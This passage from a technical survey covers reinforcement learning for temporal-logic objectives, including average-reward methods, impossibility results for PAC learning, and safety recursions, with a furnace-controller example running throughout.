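so π also maximises the satisfaction probability. The same inequalities show that a policy within 0.01 of the best limit average is within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

The drawback is the size of the machine, which needs a state for every set of transitions that might have occurred. The two-state plant has three state–action pairs, each of which could in principle lead to either state, so there are six possible transitions, 64 sets and, with the flag, 128 machine states. With ten plant states, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 400 possible transitions and about 10¹²⁰ sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities,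 the machine needs only the automaton's states and one sink. An engineer can often list the possible transitions, and the paper shows how to find suitable loops from that list in polynomial time.

### Learning by raising the discount factor

A learner still has to maximise the limit average, and most algorithms for this come with guarantees only if the agent can always get back to where it was. The machine rules that out, since a flag that goes off after the last new transition stays off. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* therefore returns to discounting, but without fixing the discount factor. In round k, the learner solves the discounted problem with

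$$\gamma = 1-\frac1k,$$

to within an error of 1/k and with a probability of failure of at most 1/k². Algorithms that can do this for any one discount factor already exist.

The proof compares the learner's policies with a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is one that maximises the discounted return for every γ < 1 close enough to 1. Every finite MDP has a positional Blackwell-optimal policy, and it also maximises the limit average.

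For any positional policy, 1 − γ times the discounted return approaches the limit average as γ approaches 1. Let Δ be the gap in limit average between the best positional policies and the next best. Because there are finitely many positional policies, this approximation is off by at most Δ/4 for all of them when γ is close enough to 1. The approximation errors for the learner's policy and the Blackwell-optimal policy therefore total at most Δ/2. Once the learner's own error contributes at most Δ/4, its policy is within 3Δ/4 of the best, which is less than Δ, so it must be one of the best. (The paper prints the bound as 4Δ/3, which would not be enough, but its own steps give 3Δ/4.) The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail and, from some round on, every policy the learner produces is optimal.

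In the choice between overhaul and drift, that round can come late. With p = 0.001 and a reward of 1 per intact minute, every successful round from the 55th on returns the overhaul. With p = 0.000001, this starts only at round 52,633. The learner doesn't know p, so it can't tell whether it has reached that point, and the theorem gives no bound on when it will. The paper reports no experiments. It suggests that in practice a learner should keep its estimates of the transition probabilities between rounds instead of starting afresh.

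### Learning without resets

The algorithm above needs a simulator that it can return to the initial state. A plant in service gives the controller one uninterrupted run. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, address this continuing setting with differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm that has no discount factor. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the best long-run reward per step, and after each step from s to s′ under action a with reward r, it computes

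$$\delta = r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

It then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η are small positive numbers. Q(s, a) thus estimates how much better or worse than average the future will be after action a.

The algorithm's convergence guarantee requires a communicating MDP, where every state can be reached from every other under some policy. A plant that can suffer permanent damage doesn't qualify. Kazemi and colleagues also restrict the goals to absolute liveness properties, which stay true when any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the start. In LTL these are the satisfiable formulas φ equivalent to F φ. GF *check* and FG *band* qualify, but G ¬*dmg* and the five-minute repair deadline don't. The goal "from some minute on, the plant always meets the deadline" does qualify.

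Even if the plant is communicating, its product with an automaton may not be. With the automaton for FG *band*, one wrong declaration leads to "failed", and without resets the agent would learn nothing more about "holding". Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton, but not the plant, to its starting state. From any product state, the agent can steer the plant back to its starting state and then reset the automaton, so the product is communicating.

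Unlimited retries would normally let the automaton accept runs that leave the band forever, so each reset has a negative reward c. Accepting transitions earn 1 and all other transitions earn 0. If p_min is the lowest long-run frequency of resets among positional policies that never stop resetting, any c below −1/p_min gives all those policies a negative average reward. For example, if p_min = 0.01, c has to be below −100. The designer doesn't know p_min, because it depends on the transition probabilities.

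This machine rewards visits to accepting transitions, the approach that failed for the rig and the routine. It works here because an absolute liveness property has a best satisfaction probability of either 0 or 1 in a communicating MDP. If the agent can satisfy the goal from some state, it can reach that state with probability 1 from any other. For example, a broken rig must be repairable, so the agent can keep repairing it until it works. Preferring frequent visits then doesn't lower the satisfaction probability, since an optimal positional policy with a positive average reward keeps visiting accepting transitions forever.

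The guarantee covers only positional policies on the product. If a controller can move the plant in and out of the band at will, it could hold the temperature in the band for one minute, leave and reset, then hold it for two minutes, then three, and so on. Its limit average would be 1, the same as for holding the band forever, but it would violate FG *band*. Differential Q-learning produces positional policies, so it doesn't produce this one.

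Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten environments with 4 to 2,592 states, comparing it with the success-sink scheme and the scheme with two discount factors. They tried 200 random parameter settings for each method in each environment and trained for 10 million steps without resets. In many of the environments, no setting of the older schemes produced a policy that satisfied the goal with positive probability. In every environment, at least one setting of the average-reward method produced a policy that satisfied the goal with probability 1, though such settings may be hard to find.

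In a second test, the older schemes could reset the environment, and the researchers tuned all the methods by hand. The table shows training times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for five of the ten environments.

| Environment | Product states | Average reward, no resets | Success sink, resets | Two discount factors, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
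| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten environments, the average-reward method was the fastest in three and the slowest in three, two of which had the largest products. So the evidence for it comes from the runs without resets. A reset penalty of 1 was enough in eight environments, and "adverse" needed 150. The proof always requires a penalty above 1, since p_min is below 1, but a model checker confirmed that the policies learned with smaller penalties were still optimal.

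### A running reward beside the specification

An operator may also care about fuel or output, which a formula such as GF *check* leaves out. The extended version of this work, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, adds a limit-average reward (mean payoff). The agent maximises this reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula.

Suppose the controller earns 1 for each minute of production, and an inspection takes up two minutes in which it earns nothing. A controller that produces for k minutes between inspections satisfies GF *check* and has an average of

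$$\frac{k}{k+2}.$$

With k = 198, the average is 0.99. No fixed k gives an average of 1, but a controller that keeps lengthening the gaps between inspections reaches it while still inspecting infinitely often. When Hahn and colleagues combined an acceptance condition with discounted reward, sometimes no optimal policy existed. With average reward, an optimal policy exists in this example, but it needs unlimited memory.

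The learning method therefore aims for a policy within a chosen distance ε of the best average. It adds one bit to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, the machine subtracts a fixed amount from every reward, large enough that the best step is worth less than the worst step with the bit at 0. An accepting transition switches the bit back to 0. The agent can also switch it back directly, or reset the automaton, but both carry a heavy penalty. In effect, the agent works for the ordinary reward but must occasionally reach an accepting transition. For a small enough β and a large enough penalty, the resulting policy satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and loses at most ε in average reward. As with the reset penalty, the values needed depend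 on the unknown environment. If the agent lets β shrink towards 0 as it runs the learned policy, the loss disappears in the limit.

Such a combination can pull a temperature controller away from its setpoint. If the specification is GF *band* and the reward is for saving fuel, the best policy heats the plant less and less often. FG *band* rules this out when the controller can hold the temperature in the band for good. But if disturbances keep pushing the temperature out of the band, every policy has satisfaction probability 0, so only the fuel reward matters and the controller never lights the furnace.

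Tests of the combined method used seven small environments with 2 to 28 states. The learned policies satisfied the specification with probability 1 in all seven, after less than two seconds of training. In the production-style example with two states, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. In the other six environments, the best possible average was 0. The learned policies came within 0.004 of it in five and scored −0.1 in the sixth.

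## Why learning cannot certify an infinite-horizon goal

In the average-reward experiments, a model checker could confirm the learned policies because it had the transition probabilities. The operator of a real plant has only a finite record of what happened, and wants to know how long that record must be before the learned policy is reliable.

For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a PAC-MDP guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ, and can calculate in advance how many samples are enough for the learned policy to be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculation uses the numbers of states and actions but not the transition probabilities. No algorithm can offer this guarantee for G ¬*dmg*.

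### A small error in a probability

Alur and colleagues trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness. An objective is robust if, for every MDP and every ε > 0, there is a margin of error such that, whenever all estimates of the transition probabilities fall within it, a policy that is optimal for the estimates is within ε of optimal in the true MDP.

They show that invariants are not robust with a two-action example adapted from Littman and colleagues. It has the same form as the environment in the proof about discounted rewards. "Hold" damages the plant with probability p each minute, while "vent" makes it safe forever with probability p and otherwise damages it at once. The satisfaction probabilities of G ¬*dmg* are:

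| p | Hold forever | Vent at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Any value between 0 and 1 | 0 | p |

If p is actually 0 but the learner estimates it as one in a billion, the policy optimal for that estimate vents immediately and destroys a plant that could have run forever.

The same error barely affects a discounted return. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per intact minute, a p of one in a billion lowers the return for holding from 100 to about 99.99999. The limit average isn't robust to this error, because it jumps from 1 to 0. That jump makes the limit average an exact translation of invariants, but it also makes learning harder.

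Changing the environment, as the success-sink scheme does, doesn't remove the problem. Alur and colleagues consider conversions that can add states and random moves but take at most one step in the original environment for each step in the new one. They prove that no such conversion can give every invariant task a robust objective while ensuring that sufficiently good policies for the new task are near-optimal for the original one.

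### Two plants that produce the same data

Alur and colleagues then prove that no algorithm has a PAC-MDP guarantee for invariants. Suppose a plant runs on pump A, and the controller can switch permanently to pump B. In plant 1, A never fails, while B damages the plant with probability p per minute. In plant 2, the pumps' roles are reversed.

Let ε be below 1/2. A policy within ε of the best in plant 1 must stay on A forever with probability at least 1 − ε, because B eventually causes damage. In plant 2, the same policy leads to damage with probability at least 1 − ε, although switching to B immediately would be safe. So no policy is within ε of the best in both plants.

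Now suppose an algorithm outputs a policy after every sample and guarantees that, with probability at least 0.9, at most N of its policies are not near-optimal. N must not depend on the transition probabilities. We can choose p small enough that, with probability at least 0.9, the 2N + 1 samples used for the first 2N + 1 policies contain no pump failure. For N = 1,000,000, p = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough. At that rate, the weak pump runs for about 38 years on average before it fails.

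As long as no failure occurs, both plants produce the same data as a third plant whose pumps never fail. In plant 1, with probability at least 0.8, no failure occurs and at least N + 1 of the policies are near-optimal for plant 1. The algorithm must therefore also produce at least N + 1 such policies in the third plant with probability at least 0.8. By the same argument, it must produce at least N + 1 policies in the third plant that are near-optimal for plant 2, with probability at least 0.8. These two events can't occur together, because there are only 2N + 1 policies and none is near-optimal for both plants. But their probabilities add to at least 1.6, which is a contradiction.

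The proof allows the learner to reset the plant whenever it likes, so access to a resettable simulator isn't enough.

### Only finitary formulas are learnable

At about the same time, Yang and colleagues proved a sharper theorem that applies to each LTL formula separately. A formula has a PAC-MDP guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it is satisfied. Non-finitary formulas have no such guarantee even when the learner can sample any action in any state without having to reach that state first.

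The basic example has a waiting state and two actions. One action moves the agent to a goal state *h* with probability p and otherwise leaves it waiting. The other moves it to a trap *q* with the same probability. The agent should satisfy F *h*, but it can only guess which action leads to *h* until it sees a transition out of the waiting state.

The chance of seeing such a transition in N samples is at most

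$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With p = 10⁻⁹ and a million samples, the learner is still guessing in about 99.9% of cases. Whatever rule it uses to guess, some assignment of the two actions makes it guess correctly at most half the time.

From this, Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples that any algorithm needs:

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a failure probability of δ = 0.1, the bound gives:

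| p | Samples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 billion |

At one sample a minute, 1.6 billion samples take about 3,000 years. Since p can be even smaller, no finite number of samples is enough for every environment.

The same argument works for other formulas if we change the labels. For GF *check*, suppose the controller inspects the sensor every minute while waiting, keeps inspecting forever after reaching *h*, and never inspects again after reaching *q*. The agent eventually leaves the waiting state with probability 1, so the probability of satisfying GF *check* equals the probability of reaching *h*.

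This construction needs a run that satisfies the formula and eventually repeats one pattern forever. There must also be a fixed departure from that pattern that would make the run violate the formula, no matter how many repetitions came first. The reverse also works, with a violating run that a departure would turn into a satisfying one. Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary formula has a run of at least one of these kinds. If a formula isn't a guarantee property, its deterministic Rabin automaton must have an accepting loop from which a path leads to a rejecting loop. Otherwise, entering an accepting loop would guarantee that the formula is satisfied, which would make it a guarantee property. A similar argument covers formulas that aren't safety properties. Together the two arguments cover every non-finitary formula, because a formula that belongs to both classes is finitary.

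The five-minute repair deadline and the hourly inspection are therefore not PAC-learnable either. Their deadlines make them easier to monitor, since a finite record can show that a violation has happened, but a learner must also rule out future violations.

For finitary formulas, the proof builds an automaton that reaches a verdict within H steps and rewards the agent with 1 if the verdict is positive. An existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards then provides the guarantee. Its sample bound contains terms proportional to H³/ε² and H⁴/ε, so it quickly becomes too large to be useful as H grows. For a thirty-year design life with one-minute steps, H is about 15.8 million and H³ is about 4 × 10²¹. A learner may need far fewer samples than the upper bound, but the designer can't rely on that.

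A finite record can still support claims about a limited period. Suppose a fixed policy runs the plant for a million minutes without damage, and the risk per minute is constant. With 95% confidence, the risk is then below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per minute, so the plant will run undamaged for the next 10,000 minutes with probability at least 0.97. The same record gives no positive lower bound on the probability that it will run undamaged forever.

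### Experiments with fifteen algorithms

Yang and colleagues also measured how existing algorithms depend on p. They combined five reward schemes with three learning algorithms, including Q-learning. One scheme came from Sadigh and colleagues, one was the scheme with two discount factors, and three were versions of the success-sink idea.

The first task was F *h* in the environment with the waiting state. The researchers tested it with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. The second task was to reach a goal in a grid with trap cells, where each attempted move left the robot in place with probability p. Here p ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 and the sample sizes from 3,540 to 90,000, or up to 150,000 for algorithms that hadn't converged by then. A training run counted as a success if the learned policy's satisfaction probability was within 0.1 of the best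 possible. The researchers repeated each setting until the standard error of the estimated success rate was at most 0.01.

In the first task, the success rate of the two-discount scheme with Q-learning rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as samples increased, and the rise came later for smaller p. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially. However, they lowered p by a constant factor at each step, so growth proportional to 1/p, which is roughly how their lower bound grows, would also look exponential. They report similar results for the other algorithms and the grid.

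In these experiments, the difficulty appears even at moderate values of p. An operator who doesn't know p can't tell which curve the plant is on, and so can't judge from the number of samples alone whether training has succeeded. But both tasks are reachability goals, so the experiments don't measure how much harder recurrence or stability conditions are. Alur and colleagues point out that algorithms for LTL goals often work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have helpful structure that worst-case theorems leave out.

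### What the designer would have to know

Both impossibility proofs rely on transitions too rare to appear in the data. One way to exclude them is to assume a known lower bound p_min on all non-zero transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues credit Brázdil and colleagues (2014) with a PAC guarantee for LTL under this assumption, and Palasamudram and colleagues build on a later method by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019).

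With this assumption, never observing an event becomes evidence that it is impossible. If an action can lead out of a set of states, the probability that it never does so in n trials is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this below 1% with p_min = 0.001, the learner needs about 4,600 trials.

But if p_min is wrong, the learner can be confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose the designer sets p_min to 0.001 in the choice between overhauling the worn valve and letting it drift, but drift actually causes damage with probability 10⁻⁶ per minute. The learner has a 99.5% chance of seeing no damage in 4,600 trials. If it sees none, it concludes that drift is safe and chooses it, although damage is certain to occur eventually.

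A second possible assumption is that the designer knows which transitions can occur, but not how likely they are. This knowledge distinguishes plant 1 from plant 2, since pump A can fail in only one of them. Alur and colleagues attribute a PAC algorithm with this assumption to Fu and Topcu (2014), whereas Yang and colleagues say the algorithm's guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

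The two descriptions are compatible, because a list of possible transitions isn't enough by itself. Suppose the controller must choose permanently between two repair procedures. Each minute, procedure A makes the plant safe forever with probability 2p, damages it with probability p, and otherwise does nothing. Procedure B swaps these two probabilities. A satisfies G ¬*dmg* with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, but the same transitions are possible under both. If p is tiny, the learner again sees nothing for a very long time. A known limit on how long the plant takes to settle would rule out such a small p.

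Other algorithms use related time scales. Palasamudram and colleagues list an expected distance measure from 2024 and the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process must run before its starting state has little effect on its current state. They attribute the mixing time to Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023).

An engineer can often list the transitions that a furnace and its valves allow, and can measure how fast the temperature settles after an ordinary disturbance. A lower bound on the probability of rare failures is much harder to justify, because such failures may never have appeared in a test. If a complete list of transitions includes damage as a possible outcome of every action in every state, every policy eventually damages the plant with probability 1. All policies then score 0 under G ¬*dmg*, so learning cannot find a better one.

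A weaker guarantee needs less time. Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can stop when its time budget runs out and return a policy with the accuracy ε it has reached. Yang and colleagues note that this ε may be 1, which is no guarantee.

### Objectives that a finite record nearly settles

The designer can instead change the objective, which gives every infinite run a score. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, so switching to one restores the guarantee. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

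The proof replaces everything after step H with a fixed continuation. The score then depends only on the first H steps, so a finite-horizon algorithm can learn a near-optimal policy. Three errors can add up: the replacement can make the learned policy look too good and the best policy look too bad, and the algorithm adds an error of its own. Keeping each below ε/3 is enough. (The paper's proof allows ε/2 for each, which is slightly too much, but this doesn't affect the theorem.)

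An LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1. Two such scores that differ by at most 1/2 are equal, so a formula is uniformly continuous only if, for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine its score. Uniform continuity therefore divides LTL formulas in the same way as the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

Discounted returns are among the learnable objectives. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after the first 459 steps can contribute at most 1% of the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9999, reaching the same bound takes 46,050 steps. For the schemes that are correct in the limit, this number of steps grows without bound as their discount factors approach 1.

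Geometric LTL, whose operators expire at random, is also learnable. The proof relies on a step in which all the operators expire at once. If each operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, the horizon for an accuracy of 0.01 is 459 steps for one operator, 46,050 for two and about 4.6 million for three.

Uniform continuity ensures that a horizon exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, so the paper requires the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can approximate the score to any chosen accuracy after reading a finite part of the run. The learner can then try H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the program never needs to read beyond step H.

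The result shows that learning is possible in principle, but the paper doesn't require the number of samples to be practical. Its general construction treats every history of H steps as a separate state. With four plant states, two actions and H = 459, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ histories. Specialised algorithms for discounted rewards do not need so many states.

Continuity isn't strictly necessary either. The paper's example is an objective that assigns 0 to the sequence *abaabaaab*…, in which the blocks of *a* keep growing, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective isn't continuous, but a policy with finite memory in a finite environment produces that exact sequence with probability 0, so the learner can pick any such policy.

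### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues (whose paper appeared in 2026) keep the original satisfaction probability and give up the sample bound instead. Their algorithm learns reachability goals without knowing p_min. It works in stages, and in stage k it assumes

$$p_{\min}=\varepsilon=\delta=\frac{1}{2^k}.$$

In each stage, the learner runs simulations and estimates the transition probabilities. It looks for end components and treats one as real once it has tried the actions inside it often enough without seeing an exit. It then merges each end component into a single state and calculates lower and upper bounds on the best probability of reaching the target. Without merging, the upper bounds of states in a loop could stay at 1 forever because each is calculated from the others, much as wrong values can persist in undiscounted Q-learning.

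Early stages may use too large a value for p_min and return bad policies. If the true p_min is 10⁻⁹, the guess is low enough from stage 30 on. For each later stage k, the theorem gives a number of simulations that makes the policy's satisfaction probability within 1/2ᵏ of the best with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ. If the second-best satisfaction probability among deterministic positional policies is 0.05 below the best, an accuracy of 1/32 excludes every inferior policy. As in the earlier limit algorithm for average rewards, the failure probabilities of all stages have a finite sum, so with probability 1 every policy returned from some stage on is optimal.

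The earlier algorithm's proof gives the same result, although Palasamudram and colleagues present this as stronger than the earlier guarantee, which they say covers only the convergence of values. They add an implementation and explain when this happens in terms of p_min and the gap between policies.

The explanation doesn't give the operator a practical stopping rule. The gap is unknown, and its worst-case lower bound is tiny. With four states, two actions and all probabilities in whole thousandths, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁵. The number of simulations is also enormous in theory. If the agent explores at random in a tenth of its steps in the same environment, the proof assumes that the chance of one simulation in stage 30 crossing the rarest transition may be only about 5 × 10⁻⁴². It therefore allows for more than 10⁴¹ simulations in that stage.

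The algorithm did much better in experiments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and some practical adjustments. In the median benchmark, the policies reached their final quality at stage 2. The same was true in the Dining Philosophers benchmark, where several processes compete for shared resources, but the lower and upper bounds only began to converge around stage 16. For many stages, the learner had an optimal policy without tight bounds to show it, and the researchers could tell it was optimal because they knew the correct answer.

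Palasamudram and colleagues say that the result extends to all LTL goals, because satisfying a formula reduces to reaching a state from which the agent can satisfy it with probability 1. In the choice between overhaul and drift, the running plant is in such a state if damage is impossible, but not if there is a one-in-a-million chance of damage each minute. Early stages may therefore classify drift as safe and correct this later. The experiments cover only reachability goals, so they don't show how quickly such corrections happen in practice.

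### Limits, regret and bounds known in advance

The word "guarantee" covers three different promises in this literature:

| Promise | What it ensures | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the limit | With probability 1, every policy is optimal from some time on | That time comes arbitrarily late, and the operator can't recognise it |
| Low regret | The average loss per episode shrinks towards 0 | Bad policies keep recurring, but more and more rarely |
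| PAC-MDP guarantee | After a number of samples known in advance, the policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ | The policy is slightly suboptimal, or the learner fails with probability at most δ |

Regret is the total satisfaction probability an agent loses by not using the best policy in every episode. Suppose that in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, an agent uses a policy that is certain to fail, and in all other episodes it uses one that is certain to succeed. In the first million episodes it fails 1,000 times, an average regret of 0.001 per episode. The average tends to 0, but the agent never permanently stops using the failing policy. Palasamudram and colleagues make this point about a regret-based algorithm for LTL by Majumdar and colleagues (2025), whose guarantee can allow infinitely many non-optimal policies even if it never fails.

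Regret guarantees don't avoid the impossibility theorems either. Suppose a designer could calculate in advance how many episodes of limited length would bring the expected average loss down to 0.001. The designer could run that many episodes and pick one of their policies at random. That policy's expected loss would be 0.001, so its loss would exceed 0.1 with probability at most 1%. The same method would work for any other accuracy and failure probability, which would give a PAC-MDP guarantee. The theorems rule out such a guarantee for non-finitary formulas, so a regret bound for these formulas with episodes of limited length must depend on something the designer doesn't know about the environment.

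Regret also averages over episodes, which makes sense in a simulator that the trainer can reset. In a plant without resets, one bad policy can cause permanent damage that later improvements can't make up for.

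## Choosing an objective for a setpoint

Most reinforcement learning scores each time step and adds up the scores. This seems natural for a setpoint, since holding one means doing well in every minute. For an invariant, such as G *band* or G ¬*dmg*, control theorists can also compute the best controller without adding up rewards.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, study how likely a controller is to keep a system inside a given set of states when the designer knows the transition probabilities. Let V_k(s) be the best probability of staying safe for k more steps from state s. V₀ is 1 in every safe state and 0 elsewhere, and

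$$V_{k+1}(s) = [s \text{ is safe}]\cdot\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V_k(s').$$

The bracket is 1 if s is safe and 0 otherwise. One unsafe state therefore makes the product for the whole run 0, no matter how many other states are safe. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) writes the same probability as the expected value of a product, with one factor of 0 or 1 for each step.

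As k grows, the values can only fall. In a finite MDP they approach the best probability V(s) of staying safe forever, which satisfies

$$V(s) = [s \text{ is safe}]\cdot\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

In the worn valve example, an overhaul has a 5% risk of damage, and letting the valve drift has a risk of 0.001 per minute. If the controller can choose again every minute, the value of the worn state starts at 1 and falls to 0.999, 0.998 and so on, until it reaches 0.95 in round 52 and stays there. So drifting is best if the plant has to survive for at most 51 minutes, and overhauling at once is best for any longer period. The final value, 0.95, is the satisfaction probability, and the calculation needs no discount factor.

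The equation for V also holds if V is 0 in every state, or half the correct value in every state. The correct solution is the greatest one with values of at most 1, so the calculation starts at 1 and works down. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) proves the corresponding result for reaching a goal, where the correct solution is the least one.

Robotics researchers use a related recursion from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing from which states a system can avoid failure. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives it for a system without randomness, where f(s, a) is the next state:

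$$V(s)=\min\bigl\{h(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\bigr\}.$$

Here h(s) is a safety margin, which is negative in failure states. For the plant, with a band from 18 to 22 degrees, it could be the distance to the nearer edge of the band. V(s) is the worst margin in the whole run under the best policy. A run that holds 20 degrees for 99 minutes and drops to 17.5 for one minute scores −0.5, although its per-minute margins add up to 197.5. A dip to 17.5 degrees also scores better than a dip to 10, whereas a yes-or-no label would treat them the same.

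So a setpoint doesn't need an additive reward, at least for a designer with a model. A learner runs into the problem that undiscounted Q-learning has, because neither recursion forces wrong estimates to shrink. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *λ-Reachability* (2026) both credit Fisac and colleagues (2019) with a remedy, which adds a discount factor. With h as the margin, it reads

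$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min\bigl\{h(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\bigr\}.$$

This equation has only one solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. *λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. This is the same random deadline as in discounted rewards, and it causes a similar error. Suppose the plant is at 20 degrees but will drop permanently to 17.5 degrees in k minutes, whatever the controller does. Its discounted value is 2 − 2.5γ^k. A positive value should mean "safe", but at γ = 0.99 the value is positive whenever the drop is at least 23 minutes away, and at γ = 0.999 whenever it is at least 224 minutes away.

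El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, try to keep the discount without moving the boundary between positive and negative values. They report that this boundary agreed with the Hamilton–Jacobi solution in their experiments, though for a reachability objective, not an invariant.

### Ties between good and bad controllers

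The better argument for adding up rewards is that a satisfaction probability counts a run that nearly meets the specification the same as one that fails completely. Suppose an excursion is possible in every minute, whatever the controller does, and that minutes are independent except that damage is permanent.

| Controller | Satisfaction probability | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| In the band 99% of the time | FG *band*: 0; GF *band*: 1 | 99 |
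| In the band 1% of the time | FG *band*: 0; GF *band*: 1 | 1 |
| Damage risk of 0.001 per minute | G ¬*dmg*: 0 | 91 |
| Damage risk of 0.0001 per minute | G ¬*dmg*: 0 | 99 |

Any operator would have a clear preference between the first two controllers, but both formulas rate them equal. The plant lasts about 17 hours on average under one of the last two controllers and a week under the other, yet G ¬*dmg* gives both the same score as a controller designed to wreck the plant.

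Such ties are common. Gao and colleagues show that if a controller can keep a system inside a set forever with probability above 0, the set must contain a smaller one where the controller can keep the system with certainty, whatever the disturbances. Few real plants have such a region if the model includes every way they can fail.

A finite horizon breaks the tie. *EigenSafe* (2025) computes the probability of staying safe for t steps under a fixed policy by applying the same operator t times, much like the recursion above but without the choice of action. Over one day (1,440 minutes), the plant survives with probability 0.24 at a risk of 0.001 per minute and 0.87 at a risk of 0.0001. The designer can also compare policies without choosing a horizon, by how fast this probability shrinks. Here it is multiplied by 0.999 each minute under one policy and by 0.9999 under the other.

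### Excursions now for time in the band later

Suppose the plant's heating element is old. If the controller keeps using it, the element lasts forever with probability 0.01. Otherwise, it fails after ten days and the plant stays cold permanently. The controller can instead have the element replaced today, which takes the plant out of the band for an hour but keeps it in the band from then on.

Replacement satisfies G *band* with probability 0, because it always involves an hour outside the band. Keeping the old element satisfies it with probability 0.01, so a controller that maximises the probability of G *band* keeps the old element. With a reward of 1 per minute in the band, the limit average is 1 for replacement and 0.01 for the old element. A discounted reward also ranks replacement higher at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.999 it ranks the old element higher, because the failure is too far in the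 future to outweigh the lost hour.

A controller that maximises a running reward will leave the band now if that gives it enough extra time in the band later. Under an invariant, a controller will never accept a guaranteed violation if any alternative might avoid one. It will only trade one risk of violation for another, such as a 5% risk from the overhaul for the risks of drift.

Most operators would want the first kind of exchange for temperature, but probably not for damage. If damage reduces reward by 1,000 units and running the furnace hot adds 2, a reward-maximising controller will run it hot even if that raises the probability of damage by up to 0.2 percentage points. A larger penalty lowers this limit, but never to zero. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which discusses objectives for advanced AI systems, argues that some exchanges of this kind are illegitimate, and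 that designers shouldn't treat active constraints as weighted terms in a single loss.

### Deadlines that can be missed

Bounded response, such as "back in the band within five minutes", is a compromise between requiring the temperature to stay in the band and requiring only that it eventually return. As a formula, it still gives no partial credit, so a plant scores 0 if, with probability 1, it eventually misses a deadline.

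The designer can keep the deadline and score each excursion separately. A reward machine counts consecutive minutes outside the band. The reward is 1 per minute, but it drops to 0 from the sixth consecutive minute outside the band until the temperature returns and the count resets. The machine has no sink state where rewards end permanently, so the controller can still gain reward by bringing the temperature back after a missed deadline.

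One controller might let the temperature leave the band for four minutes in every 100, while another lets it leave for 20 minutes in a row once in every 1,000. The second keeps the temperature in the band more of the time, 98% compared with 96%. But the first never misses a deadline, so its reward averages 1 per minute, while the second has 15 overdue minutes per 1,000 and averages 0.985. If goods in a cold store spoil after five warm minutes, the deadline reward ranks the two controllers correctly.

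The machine also doesn't penalize the first five minutes of any excursion. If the designer adds a reward for saving energy, the controller can let the temperature leave the band for five minutes, bring it back for one minute, and repeat. A small extra reward for each minute in the band would discourage this, but the designer would have another relative weight to set.

### Formulas with discounts inside

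The deadline machine puts partial credit into the reward. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, put it into the logic instead. They use a version of LTL in which a run gets a score between 0 and 1, adapted from work by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1:

- F_λ p scores λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p holds, and 0 if p never holds.
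- G_λ p scores 1 − λⁿ, where n is the first step at which p fails, and 1 if p never fails.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the score from 1.

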